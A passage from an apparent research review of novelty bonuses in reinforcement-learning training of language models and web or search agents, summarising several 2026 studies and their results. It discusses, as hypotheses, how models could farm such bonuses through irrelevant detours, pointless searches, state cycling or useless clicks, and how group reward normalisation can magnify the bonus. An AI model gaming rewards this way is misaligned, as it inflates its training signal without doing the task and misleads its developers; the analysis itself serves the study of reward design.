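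Another solution is to reward novelty only in correct answers, as Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, do. They turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compare it with earlier answers to the same question:

bonus = 1 − (similarity to the closest earlier answer) if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

With this bonus alone, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 47.1% to 51.1%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 66.4% to 70.6%.

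A model can't earn this bonus through what Hu and colleagues call "diverse failures", but it could presumably earn it by adding an irrelevant detour to a correct solution. The incentive would be strongest on easy questions, where every answer is right and only novelty is left to reward. On questions where every answer is wrong, the bonus is zero, as in MERCI. Hu and colleagues handle those questions without a novelty bonus, by restarting the model from a promising point in one of its failed attempts.

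### Novelty bonuses for models that search and click

Models that use tools are closer to the agent in DoorKey, because they can take actions irrelevant to the task. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a small set of paragraphs. Some questions required a second search that depended on the result of the first. A correct answer earned a reward of 1. In one run, they also added 0.1 to an attempt's reward if no other attempt in the same training batch had retrieved the same set of paragraphs.

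On the two-step questions, the untrained model solved 77% at least once in 64 attempts. Training on the task reward alone raised this to 81%, and training with the bonus raised it to 78%. This is weak evidence that the bonus did harm, because a computing problem stopped the bonus run at step 700 of 1,000, and the run without a bonus was also at 78% at step 850. Zhai and colleagues call the comparison indicative only. They suggest the bonus added little because the untrained model already tried around 40 different search sequences per question.

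The design could let agents farm the bonus. Each question came with ten paragraphs, eight of them irrelevant, so one pointless search could make a set unique. Although the bonus has a coefficient of only 0.1, GRPO can magnify its effect by rescaling rewards within each group. Suppose all eight answers to a question are wrong and four of them earn the bonus. After rescaling, those four have an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same as if four answers had been right and none had earned a bonus. Advantage normalisation in PPO can enlarge a small bonus in the same way. Hu and colleagues avoid this by adding their bonus after the rescaling. Zhai and colleagues did not report how many irrelevant searches their agents made, so it is unknown whether the agents farmed the bonus.

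In *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026) designed their novelty reward to prevent farming. Their agent explores web applications and earns a reward of 1 whenever a click runs program code that has not yet run in the session. They require novelty to be persistent, meaning that a state never counts as new twice, because otherwise the agent could collect reward by cycling through a few states. The record of executed code is therefore kept even when the browser returns to the start page, which makes it a lifetime count for that application.

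This rules out repeating the same cycle, but not clicking through new but useless menus. However, the total bonus is limited because an application contains a finite amount of code. The training method also optimizes the bonus less strongly than reinforcement learning would. A general-purpose model explored 86 applications, and the researchers kept each episode up to the last step that ran new code. They then trained a smaller model to imitate those actions. In ten unfamiliar applications, the smaller model ran new code on an average of 20.7 steps out of 50, compared with 8.4 for the better of two other small agents.

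Tian and colleagues set no task other than exploration, so they used the same measure as both the training signal and the test score. A click that opened an irrelevant settings page counted as much as one that opened the checkout.
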